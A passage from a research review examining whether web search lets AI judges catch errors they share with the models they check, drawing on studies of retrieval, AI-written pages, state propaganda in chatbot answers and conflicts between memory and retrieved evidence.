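| One search, with summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

These gains are encouraging because a model judging its own answers is an extreme case of overlap between judge and author. Search also corrected a shared error in the study. One model answered that Erica Campbell sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, and judges without search accepted this. SAGE found sources naming Melonie Daniels and rejected the answer.

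The 0.91 was the highest agreement. When GPT-4o-mini judged two other models' answers to AmbigQA, agreement was 0.80 and 0.75. Agreement also depended on the search engine. With three rounds on AmbigQA, replacing the original engine with Brave gave 0.85, and replacing it with Tavily gave 0.70. GPT-4, given the dataset's reference answers, scored only 0.70 on GPT-4o-mini's AmbigQA answers. This is odd because the human annotators also relied mainly on those references.

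Performance fell with a fourth round, which the team attributes to redundant and irrelevant material. They also examined 100 cases where SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 32, the judge misread accurate evidence or reasoned badly from it. Poor queries caused 23 of the disagreements and incomplete evidence caused 15.

Pavlíček's team found no clear benefit from further searching. They tested the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets, comparing a single search with methods that let the model judge whether it had enough evidence, plan a list of questions, or choose its own search tools. When the model searched small collections built from the datasets' own evidence, these methods took two to seven times as many model calls as a single search, and none consistently improved accuracy.

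The first search had already found a complete set of evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted, and for 33 of these the judge had received the complete evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic consistency rules overturned it.

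One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the right sentence and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict, an error that another search could not have corrected. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Differences in setup help reconcile the two studies. SAGE reads only three short excerpts per search, and AmbigQA's questions are often ambiguous, so SAGE's first search leaves more room for improvement. Pavlíček's system starts with better retrieval and a specific claim. Repeated searching probably helps when the first search was poor, but a judge that misreads its evidence needs a different fix.

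### Why it helps to look up familiar facts

Search can clearly help with events after a model's training. Less obviously, it can also help with facts from documents the model trained on, partly because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it.

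To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. They had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

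To pass the recall test, a model had to succeed on all four questions, whereas success on either storage task was enough to count a fact as stored. The failure rate on a single, ordinary question would therefore be lower than 25–33%.

Two models may share an error even if neither has learned anything false. If neither can recall when a minor bridge opened, the first may guess a plausible year, and the second, acting as judge, has no known date to compare it with. Retrieving a page that gives the date largely removes the need for recall, because the judge only has to read it.

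In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of retrieval's benefit comes from new information. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. Because they controlled the training data, they could build one search collection from text a model had seen and another from text it had not. At test time, each question came with five retrieved passages.

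Their main measure was the *perplexity* of the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. Let P₀ be the perplexity without retrieval, Pₛ the perplexity with seen text and Pᵤ the perplexity with unseen text. Singh and colleagues divide the gain from unseen text into two parts:

*access benefit* = P₀ − Pₛ

*novelty premium* = Pₛ − Pᵤ

The access benefit is the gain from retrieving text the model has already seen. The novelty premium is the extra gain from retrieving text it has never seen. Suppose perplexity is 10 without retrieval, 8.4 with seen text and 8 with unseen text. The access benefit is then 1.6 and the novelty premium is 0.4, so seen text provides 80% of the full gain.

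In models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, seen text still gave 72–92% of the gain. The extra gain from unseen text was largest in models with little training for their size and generally approached zero with more training.

A lower perplexity does not guarantee a better answer, because the correct answer can become more probable while a wrong one remains the model's first choice. The choice of measure also reversed one finding. Smaller models improved more in perplexity, but larger ones improved more in accuracy on the multiple-choice tests.

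In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly and used larger models. They trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, and then let each search the datasets it was trained on. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, retrieval raised the smallest model's accuracy from 48.7% to 60.6% and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%. Matching these gains through pretraining alone would have taken about five times as much computation on average, and about three times as much for the largest model.

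The full datasets included text that the smaller models had not been trained on, so Fang and colleagues also searched random subsets about as large as each model's training data. The MMLU gains were similar.

The gain was far larger on SimpleQA, a test of short and often obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 74.0% with it. Meta's own training data for the model probably overlapped with the search collection, but Fang and colleagues could not check this.

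Retrieval from the pretraining corpus can therefore recover facts that a model has forgotten, but it cannot by itself correct a falsehood that the corpus repeats. The carry-over rate, s, should be close to 0 for forgotten facts and close to 1 for falsehoods that dominate the sources, so the value of s for search as a whole depends heavily on the proportion of each.

Singh et al. and Fang et al. did not measure that mix. They scored small and medium-sized models one at a time on benchmark questions, and did not test whether judges share fewer errors once they can search.

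### When search misses the right page

A document can only correct a model if the search finds it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, using news that was usually less than a day old. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports in six languages, and six chatbots from four companies answered them with web search on.

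The chatbots were right 88.1% of the time. Three models then classified the 1,497 errors by majority vote:

| Cause of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the right source but misread it | 3.3% |
| Other causes | 25.2% |

The classifiers agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. The contrast with SAGE is still large, since poor reasoning from accurate evidence was the biggest category there. The difficulty of finding the evidence probably explains much of the difference. SAGE's questions came mostly from established trivia and encyclopaedia datasets, whereas a detail from that morning's news may be on only a few pages.

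A chatbot may also be blocked from the page that has the answer. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and three of the six chatbots cited it in 0.2% of their answers or fewer. They could still answer many questions using other outlets, but those outlets sometimes gave different details.

Chatbots answered 79.3% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other languages. Searches in Hindi tended to return English sources. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the English sources gave 10–12%, and chatbots answered with that figure.

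Suzgun and colleagues report similar wrong substitutions in all four companies' chatbots. Search can thus give several models the same error even if they didn't learn it in training. The researchers do not say how often this happened, and they ran all their searches from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. Some of these answers, though wrong for the question asked, may be correct under another definition or for another year.

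A false detail in the question can also mislead a search. For example, a BBC article credited a 53% figure to the Center for Progressive Reform, but the team's question credited it to the Heritage Foundation. Across 100 such questions, GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. These questions were deliberately misleading, and the chatbots had to answer them rather than check a claim, but fact-checkers often receive false details too.

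Sometimes the collection itself is incomplete. Fang and colleagues found that common text versions of Wikipedia often omit tables, bullet points and the summary boxes beside articles, where a bridge's opening date is likely to be. Llama 3.1 8B answered 55.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly with one of these versions and 69.0% with a more careful and more recent extraction.

Adding the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA cites raised this to 85.2%. Only a small fraction of those pages were in Common Crawl, so searching a corpus built from Common Crawl can't correct errors about facts that were never in it.

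Pavlíček's team repeated their test with a larger collection, made up of all of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and none of the more elaborate search methods they tried recovered the loss. The archives contained every page the human fact-checkers cited for only 39 of 99 claims from real public debate.

On Wikipedia, the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". A large collection nearly always contains a passage related to the claim, and the judge may mistake it for proof.

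The effect of a failed search depends on how the checker then labels the claim. BAFE treats an unsupported claim as false, so it would reject both the wrong date for the Forth Bridge and the right one. A checker that labels the claim "not enough information" leaves it for a person to resolve.

When a search fails, the worst outcome for catching shared errors is that the judge answers from memory, as SAGE's judge did in 13 of the 100 disagreements. The verdict then depends on the judge's training again, although it looks like the result of a search. A checker should therefore record failed searches separately instead of forcing a choice between true and false.

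## When retrieved sources repeat the errors in the training data

Sometimes a search finds relevant pages, the judge reads them correctly, and the verdict is still wrong because the pages contain the same falsehood that the models learned in training. These cases raise the carry-over rate, s, and more careful reading won't prevent them. They can arise when the search index holds the same pages as the training corpus, when pages repeat text from one another, when models write the pages, or when the query and the ranking favour pages that agree with the model.

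### The same pages in the corpus and the index

Search engines and AI developers both collect pages from the public web, so a misconception repeated on thousands of pages is probably in both the search index and the training data. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) cites a *Nature* study of a widely used open training dataset, which found that almost a quarter of the dataset's text about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media. Lin and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, also found chatbots citing Chinese state media in their answers. A model can therefore learn a claim from state media and later find the same outlets confirming it.

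The web usually contains refutations of a popular misconception too, so the result depends on which pages the search returns. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, came closest to testing this. They took 50 myths, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, and asked four models whether each was true. They then repeated each question with the best keyword match from a fixed collection of web passages added to the prompt.

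The passage helped three of the four models. Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths without it and none with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, rising from 8% to 10%. These are small numbers, since 8% is four myths and Gemini's rise is one. Some of the myths are also debatable. One is that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people, and a model that accepts this isn't clearly wrong.

Retrieval may have helped mostly by prompting the models to use what they already knew. Koopman and Zuccon also tried model-written passages arguing against each myth. With these, three of the models accepted no myths, and GPT-4o accepted 8%, down from 24%. The passages contained no outside information, so if models accept fewer myths after retrieval, that doesn't prove that information from the web corrected them.

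Results for one list of myths may not hold for another. The models Koopman and Zuccon tested accepted far fewer myths than people do, but *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that models did worse than people on autism. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini answered an average of 44.8% of its 28 items wrongly, compared with 36.2% for human participants.

A direct test would collect popular wrong answers that several models share, give the models live web search, and count the errors that remain. No study appears to have done this. Two others come near it, but neither isolates the errors that matter here:

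- Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025), in *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, used questions from a test set on health misinformation. Search engines gave correct answers 50–70% of the time and language models about 80%, and adding search results improved the smaller models by up to 30%. Many of the search engines' failures came from results that didn't address the question, which is a different problem from results that repeat a myth.
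- Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, tested three models on real users' questions and found that web search did not consistently improve their answers. To score factual accuracy, they used an automated checker that runs its own Google searches. A falsehood that dominates Google's results would pass this checker, so the study can't detect it.

For popular misconceptions, s is still unknown, but it is probably well below 1 when refutations are easy to find, as they are for famous myths.

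### Ten pages from one source

A judge that finds ten pages in agreement may treat them as ten confirmations. The formula for the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n−1)ρ), applies to pages as well as to judges. Suppose ten pages all copied the Forth Bridge's opening date from one encyclopaedia entry. If the entry is wrong, all ten pages are wrong, so ρ is 1 and the pages count as 10 / (1 + 9) = 1 vote. If a few of the writers checked the date and ρ is 0.9, the pages count as 1.1 votes.

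How confident a judge should be depends heavily on whether the pages are independent. Suppose the date is either 1890 or 1892, both seem equally likely at first, and a typical page is right 80% of the time. One page that gives 1892 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of that date. Ten independent pages that give 1892 raise the odds to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, but ten copies of one page leave them at 4 to 1.

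Copies can also outvote the independent pages in the same results. Suppose seven of ten pages share an origin and the other three are independent of them and of each other, so there are four separate origins. If the judge gives every page one vote, the average correlation across the 45 pairs of pages is 21/45, or 0.47, and the ten pages are equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Discarding six of the seven copies raises this to four.

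When many sites repeat a claim, their common origin may be hard to see. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. The story began with a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point*, and a network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread it. When asked about the story, Meta AI attributed it to a 2025 report by *Le Point*, but the magazine had published no such report. Meta AI added, in the sixth paragraph of its answer, that it could find no official confirmation.

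### Pages written by models

Models now write many of the pages that other models retrieve. If an AI-written page contains a mistake that models share, a judge that retrieves the page gets a claim close to the one it would have made without searching.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the internet company Naver, measured how quickly such pages can take over search results. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and downloaded ten pages for each from Google. They then had GPT-5-nano write 20 more pages per question by merging random selections of the original ten. They told it to write like a specialist in search rankings and to include distinctive keywords from the originals. They added the new pages one at a time, until these made up 67% of the pool.

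They ranked the pages in two ways, with a standard keyword method and with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also answered the questions, and the larger GPT-5-mini graded its answers against the known ones.

| | No AI-written pages | 67% AI-written, keyword ranking | 67% AI-written, model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of top ten results | 0% | 81% | 80% |
| AI-written share of pages cited | 0% | 87% | 82% |
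| Correct answers | 68% | 68% | 70% |

Answer accuracy held steady partly because about 67% of the AI-written pages matched the known answer, compared with 52% of the originals. The average page in the pool was therefore noticeably more accurate by the end, yet the answers barely improved. One likely reason is that the new pages only repackaged information from the original ten, so they gave the model no new evidence.

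The average also doesn't show what happens when several of the original pages make the same mistake, which is the case that matters most for shared errors. The merged pages would tend to repeat the mistake, and a search would return about eight new versions of it. Yu and colleagues did not examine these cases separately.

They did test deliberately false pages. GPT-5-nano wrote these without using the original articles and replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. Once such pages made up half or more of the pool, they filled 19–24% of the top ten places under keyword ranking, and accuracy fell by up to three points. Model ranking kept out nearly all of them. That is encouraging, but the false details were arbitrary. A ranking model may reject a strange number because it conflicts with the other pages or with what the model learned. Neither conflict would arise with a misconception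 that the ranking model and the other pages share.

A false claim can also survive in pages that don't endorse it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles over five rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one version, articles from the previous round came back as source material, and in the other, outside material replaced them. Compared with outside material, the returning articles raised the share of final articles containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by 8.3 points.

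An article that says "some accounts place the launch in Florida" doesn't endorse that location, but it passes the detail on to the next writer. A checker that only looks for pages mentioning a claim would also count the article as another source. Liu used only twelve facts, and false accounts outnumbered true ones by three to one in the outside material, so the size of the effect may be very different on the real web.

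In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly retrieves its own writing. Both work at Graphite Growth, a marketing firm, and many of their questions came from the firm's prompt-tracking tool. Each simulation started with a question and real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model answered the question ten times using those pages, then expanded an answer into an online article. The article replaced one of the pages or joined a pool that the model searched, and the process repeated. In a harsher version, ten articles replaced all the pages at once.

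In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. For questions that compared products, people or places, this meant all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, it meant GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. A few simulations had converged before the first article was added, but control runs without the model's own articles did not converge.

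Druck and Smith's results show that answers became less varied, but don't show that they became less accurate. Their questions were mostly matters of opinion, such as who the best Twitch streamers are or how to improve one's personal branding. They left out factual questions on purpose, because those have one correct answer and a model should give it every time.

Chance had a large influence on which answer survived. When the team ran the streamer question nine times, a different set of names won each time. This matters for shared errors because, if a model gave the wrong date for a bridge in some of its answers, the same process could plausibly settle on the right date or the wrong one.

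Second, the model cited its own articles far more often than other pages. Early in the simulations, it cited 38.9% of them, compared with 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of pages written by people. Quality explained only part of this gap. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the rest.

Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model preferred its own style or pages that matched what it would have written. They also did not test whether one company's model favours another's articles. If the preference is for matching content, a judge would also favour articles by any other model with the same misconception, so using a judge from a different company would not help much.

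AI-written pages are already common in search results. According to an automated detector, 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 were wholly or partly AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. Detectors make mistakes, and recommendation questions probably attract more AI-written pages than questions about topics such as treaties.

### Queries and rankings that favour the expected answer

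A model that searches for support may miss good pages even when the index contains them. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) tested this with a fact-checker called HerO, which has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim and then searches for real documents that resemble them. If the model treats the claim as true, it may write a supportive article, which would lead HerO to retrieve supportive documents.

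To exaggerate this effect, Bakke and Heggelund told Llama 3.1 8B to write articles that supported each of 500 claims, articles that refuted it, and balanced articles. They then ran the rest of the process separately on each version. When they compared any two versions, 44–58% of the documents found appeared in only one version's results. That difference is large, but if each search returned the same number of documents, any two versions still shared 59–72% of their results.

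The verdicts changed much less. With supportive articles, the share of claims labelled "supported" was four percentage points higher than with the ordinary system, and the share labelled "refuted" was four points lower. The other versions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points. These are net changes, so if 30 claims moved from "refuted" to "supported" and 30 others moved the opposite way, the shares would stay the same even though 60 verdicts had changed. On a score that also requires adequate evidence, the supportive version's result fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

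The effect is likely to be larger elsewhere, for two reasons. Llama refused to write at least one of the supportive articles for 94 of the 500 claims, including that 5G causes COVID-19, so the supportive search was less biased than intended. HerO also searched a fixed store that leaned towards major news outlets and fact-checking sites. A one-sided query there may still return a fair account, whereas on the open web it can lead to sites that promote the claim. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, where the collection supported the right and wrong answers equally, a wrong starting hypothesis did far more damage.

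The ranking system can add its own bias. Developers train dense retrievers on questions paired with documents that annotators marked as relevant. Annotators see only a small part of any collection, and the documents they mark tend to be of certain kinds. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, asked whether retrievers learn to favour those kinds of document regardless of the question.

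To test whether retrievers would learn a planted bias, the researchers first added a meaningless tag to 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. After training, the retrievers were worse at finding relevant documents that lacked the tag. A keyword method, which doesn't learn from annotations, didn't have this problem.

They then studied three widely used retrievers. A simple classifier could often predict whether annotators were likely to have marked a document as relevant, using only the retriever's internal representation of the document and no question. Documents the classifier scored highly tended to be broad, self-contained explanations of mainstream topics, while low-scoring ones were more often practical, technical or fragmentary. The retrievers ranked low-scoring documents lower even when they were relevant. This was also true among Wikipedia paragraphs matched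 for features such as length, although the evidence from real retrievers is still correlational.

Scores from different retrievers correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7, so two judges with different search systems may miss the same documents. This could be a serious problem for misconceptions, because a popular overview that repeats a myth has the features that retrievers favour, and the technical report that refutes it may lack them. Valentini and colleagues did not measure the effect on final answers, so how often this happens is unknown.

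### An invented petition and an audit of propaganda

Chinese state media and related sites reported the invented claim that eight million people in Taiwan had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. Lin and Blachez, who list this among provably false claims, asked chatbots about it in English and Mandarin, and several repeated it as fact.

When asked neutrally in Mandarin, Mistral's assistant Vibe confirmed that millions had signed the petition, "according to multiple media reports", and cited the state news agency Xinhua. When asked in English, it found no credible evidence that the petition existed. DeepSeek cited a site run by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which reported that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, part of a network of 13 fake news sites. The French government agency Viginum says Chinese state media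 employees run the network.

A third of Taiwan's population is about eight million people, so these reports were almost certainly versions of one claim. Chatbots from three companies agreed and cited three different outlets, so a judge that relied on the number of chatbots or outlets in agreement would have been badly misled.

Eleven chatbots tested on ten false pro-China claims repeated them in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the dominance of state-sponsored content on Mandarin websites. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

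NPR's audit gives a more favourable picture, mainly because it also tested ordinary search engines. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. In July 2026, they put these questions in English to six popular chatbots with web access and four search engines.

The chatbots clearly debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives.

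The two audits' results are more similar than they look. Chatbots debunked the claims in about three quarters of answers in one audit, so about a quarter of answers failed or were muddled, and Lin and Blachez found false claims in 24% of answers in English. The audits tested different claims and chatbots, so the match may be partly luck. But both results are consistent with chatbots often repeating propaganda and still doing better than a page of links.

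Chatbots may do better because they can compare sources and comment on them. When NPR asked about the Taiwanese petition, ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than from audited petition data. However, NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every narrative in the audit, so a claim that nobody has investigated would be a harder test.

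Earlier audits don't show whether web search itself helps. NewsGuard found false claims in 18% of chatbots' answers about news in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Over that year, chatbots added web search but also stopped declining questions, which would raise the rate of false claims even if the answers they gave were no less accurate.

A lack of reliable pages may matter more than deliberate attempts to flood the web. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, 2025), a small study, found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated chatbots. When chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites, the cause could be a lack of credible coverage. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If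 so, blocking known propaganda sites won't be enough for subjects that reliable outlets barely cover.

### What curated sources change

A *curated source* is a collection whose contents a named body selects or reviews, such as official filings or a database of medical guidelines. Searching a curated source instead of the open web avoids most copied and AI-written pages.

In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), Masanneck, Epping and colleagues measured the benefit of whitelisting in neurology. They put 130 questions to three versions of the search assistant Perplexity, first with the open web and then with only two sites, the American Academy of Neurology's and its journals'. Neurologists graded each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setting had produced it.

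| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest version gained the most. In the two stronger versions, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, and most of the gain came from inaccurate answers becoming correct. The test also favoured the restricted search, because the questions came from guidelines published on those two sites. A real patient's question may have no answer there.

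Curation can help with shared errors in several ways, but each has limits:

A summary can add mistakes that aren't in the original record. NPR cites research at Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. A newspaper report from the week the Forth Bridge opened is better evidence about the bridge than a travel site. But a record is evidence only of what its author knew. A company's filing shows what the company reported, which may be wrong.

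A good collection records who produced each document and which sources that document relies on, so a judge can recognise when two documents have the same origin. Knowing who produced a document doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. Xinhua, an official agency with named editors, was Vibe's source for the false petition. Mistral told NewsGuard that Vibe relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, so the vetting either missed Xinhua or allowed it.

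A claim about who holds an office or which treatment doctors recommend can be true one year and false the next. Dated versions of a document let the judge choose the one that applied at the relevant time. They also show which page came first, which helps trace copying. But an official collection can be slow to change, and until it is updated, every checker that uses it will give the same outdated answer.

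Searching in several languages can reach reporters who didn't rely on the same sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only existing refutation was in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found and summarised it. But translations of one article are still one source, and adding a language can bring in falsehoods as well as corrections, as Vibe's two answers about the petition show.

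Curators leave things out because of their remit, budget or beliefs. A neurology guideline may omit a rare condition, and an official archive may exclude complaints against the officials who run it. When a curated source doesn't cover a claim, the checker should answer "not enough information" and, if the claim matters, search a second collection with different curators.

### Judging whether two sources are independent

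Two sources are independent if an error in one would not make the same error more likely in the other. A judge or a human reviewer can check this in steps, which follow from the arithmetic of copied pages rather than from an experiment:

1. **State the exact claim.** Two pages may agree that a petition exists but disagree about how many people signed it. Only the number needs checking if the number is in dispute.
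2. **Trace each page back.** Follow its links, credits and phrases such as "according to" until they lead to a record, a witness, a measurement or a dead end. Open the origin and confirm that it contains the claim, a step that would have exposed the story attributed to *Le Point*.
3. **Compare the origins.** If both pages lead to the same one, count them as one source.
4. **Look for signs of copying where a page names no origin.** Correct facts reveal little, because two careful writers will agree on them anyway. An identical misspelling or an odd rounding reveals much more. If one writer in 100 would make a particular slip, two independent writers would both make it in only one pair in 10,000.
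5. **Check who controls the pages.** Sites with different names may belong to the same owner, government or network.
6. **Consider whether models wrote them.** Two AI-written pages can contain the same mistake without copying. Unless such pages cite separate evidence that supports the claim, they should count as one source at most, and as none if the aim is to check another model's answer.
7. **Ask whether either source could have found something different.** Two reporters who counted a crowd separately could have disagreed. Two who both quoted the police estimate could not.
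8. **Count the origins.** If the links between two pages remain unclear, treat them as one source and record the doubt.

The original record for the petition would be the platform's own data, with some protection against fake or repeated signatures. Reports from Xinhua, Sputnik and AmigoNews can't replace it. Chinese state media employees reportedly run AmigoNews, which ties it to the same interests as Xinhua. Sputnik belongs to a different government, but its figure matches theirs, and nothing suggests that it counted signatures itself. The three outlets should therefore count as at most one source, which has a stake in the answer and has published no data. A checker that had only these three pages should answer "not enough information", however many other sites repeated the number.

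## How models weigh retrieved evidence against what they remember

A judge that has traced its sources still has to weigh them against its own memory, and it can err by trusting either one too much. The Forth Bridge, for example, opened in 1890. If a model remembers 1892 and keeps that date after finding a page with the correct one, the search hasn't helped. If it remembers 1890 but switches to 1892 because a page gives that date, the search has made its answer worse.

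In both cases, the model has a remembered date and a page that gives a different one. An instruction to trust pages more, or to trust memory more, can therefore fix one mistake and cause the other.

### Facts that changed after training

Facts that have changed are a good test of whether models give up a wrong answer, because a model trained before the change can only have learned the old value. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by the models' developers. The facts concern drug labels, company finances, athletes' clubs, deaths, senior company officers and chemical classifications.

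They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, they asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site. The answer was wrong, because Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

For the main comparison, the team saved ten search results for each fact and gave every model the same ten, which always included a page with the current answer. They tested Luna and six open-weight configurations, all of which could open the listed pages.

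Search helped every model. In one task, models had to judge whether a statement giving either the current value or the outdated one was accurate. Without search, they were right on 46–58% of the statements they judged, and search raised this by 27–42 percentage points. These percentages exclude statements the models declined to judge, so they understate the benefit. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave 128 correct verdicts without search and 394 with it.

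A model that always gave the old value would have scored close to zero without search. Scores near 50% suggest that the models often had no firm memory and were guessing, so only some of these facts test a conflict between memory and evidence.

The models differed greatly in how much they read. gpt-oss-120b answered without opening any page in 2.6% of its searches, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76.0%. Luna did so in 9.9% with the saved results, but in 53.6% with its own search tool. Answers based only on *snippets*, the short extracts in a list of results, were outdated more often:

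| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Unfaithful citations | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Reading depth may not explain the whole difference. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, also opened the fewest pages, so part of the gap may come from weaker models reading less.

The gap was largest for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about athletes' clubs were outdated, compared with one of the 48 answers that cited an opened page. The new club appeared in the snippets for 72% of athletes and the old club for 70%, so a model that read only snippets often had to choose between two clubs.

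Across all reading depths, 112 of 2,988 answers (3.7%) were outdated. The carry-over rate, s, is therefore probably low for outdated facts when the results include a current page, though a live search may not return one.

An *unfaithful citation* is one where the cited page contradicts the answer. When models gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a source for it, 27 of 33 citations were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 when the answer was current. The models probably took the outdated answer from memory or from another search result, then attached a page they had not read properly. Comparing the citation with the page would expose this error, but it would not have exposed the PayPal error, because the old article did support the answer.

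Several models also tended to fail on the same questions. Where Luna had given an outdated answer with its own search tool, 12 of 93 answers (12.9%) in the saved-results test were also outdated, compared with 61 of 1,215 (5.0%) where Luna had been right. The team found a similar link for seven of the nine kinds of failure it examined.

This is evidence that models share errors after search, but it does not identify the cause. Some questions are harder for every model, and questions about athletes produced most of the severe failures. The overlap was also far from complete, since most answers to the questions Luna failed were not outdated.

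### When the page is already in the prompt

A model that gives an outdated answer may have missed the right page, or it may have read the page and kept the old answer. To distinguish between these explanations, Walters and colleagues gave models 50 statements that each named an athlete's former club, with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the statement.

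| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| List of search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search results and made no mistakes when the page was in the prompt, so its failures came from not reading the page. Qwen still accepted eight statements when the page contradicting them was in the prompt. It also did much worse with search results than with no evidence, perhaps because the snippets often named the old club.

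The team then looked inside the same three models to see what the page changed. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the *logit lens* converts the model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next words. The team asked which club an athlete played for, in a prompt with a short list of facts that included the old club. They then added the current Wikipedia page and calculated two changes:

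Δ_new = the new club's score with the page − its score without the page

Δ_old = the old club's score with the page − its score without the page

If the page works as it should, Δ_new is positive and Δ_old is negative. When Qwen switched to the new club, Δ_new averaged +9.46 and Δ_old averaged −7.39 over the upper third of its layers. When it kept the old club, the averages were +3.42 and −2.41, so the page still pushed Qwen in the right direction, but not far enough to change its answer.

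When Qwen failed, the new club typically ranked ahead of the old one in some of the upper layers, and the old club overtook it in the last few. gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal, but in Gemma the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

These readings describe the failures but do not establish their cause, because the team did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed. The sample was small, with nine failures for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The prompt's list of facts also named the old club, so the models may have copied it from there instead of recalling it from training.

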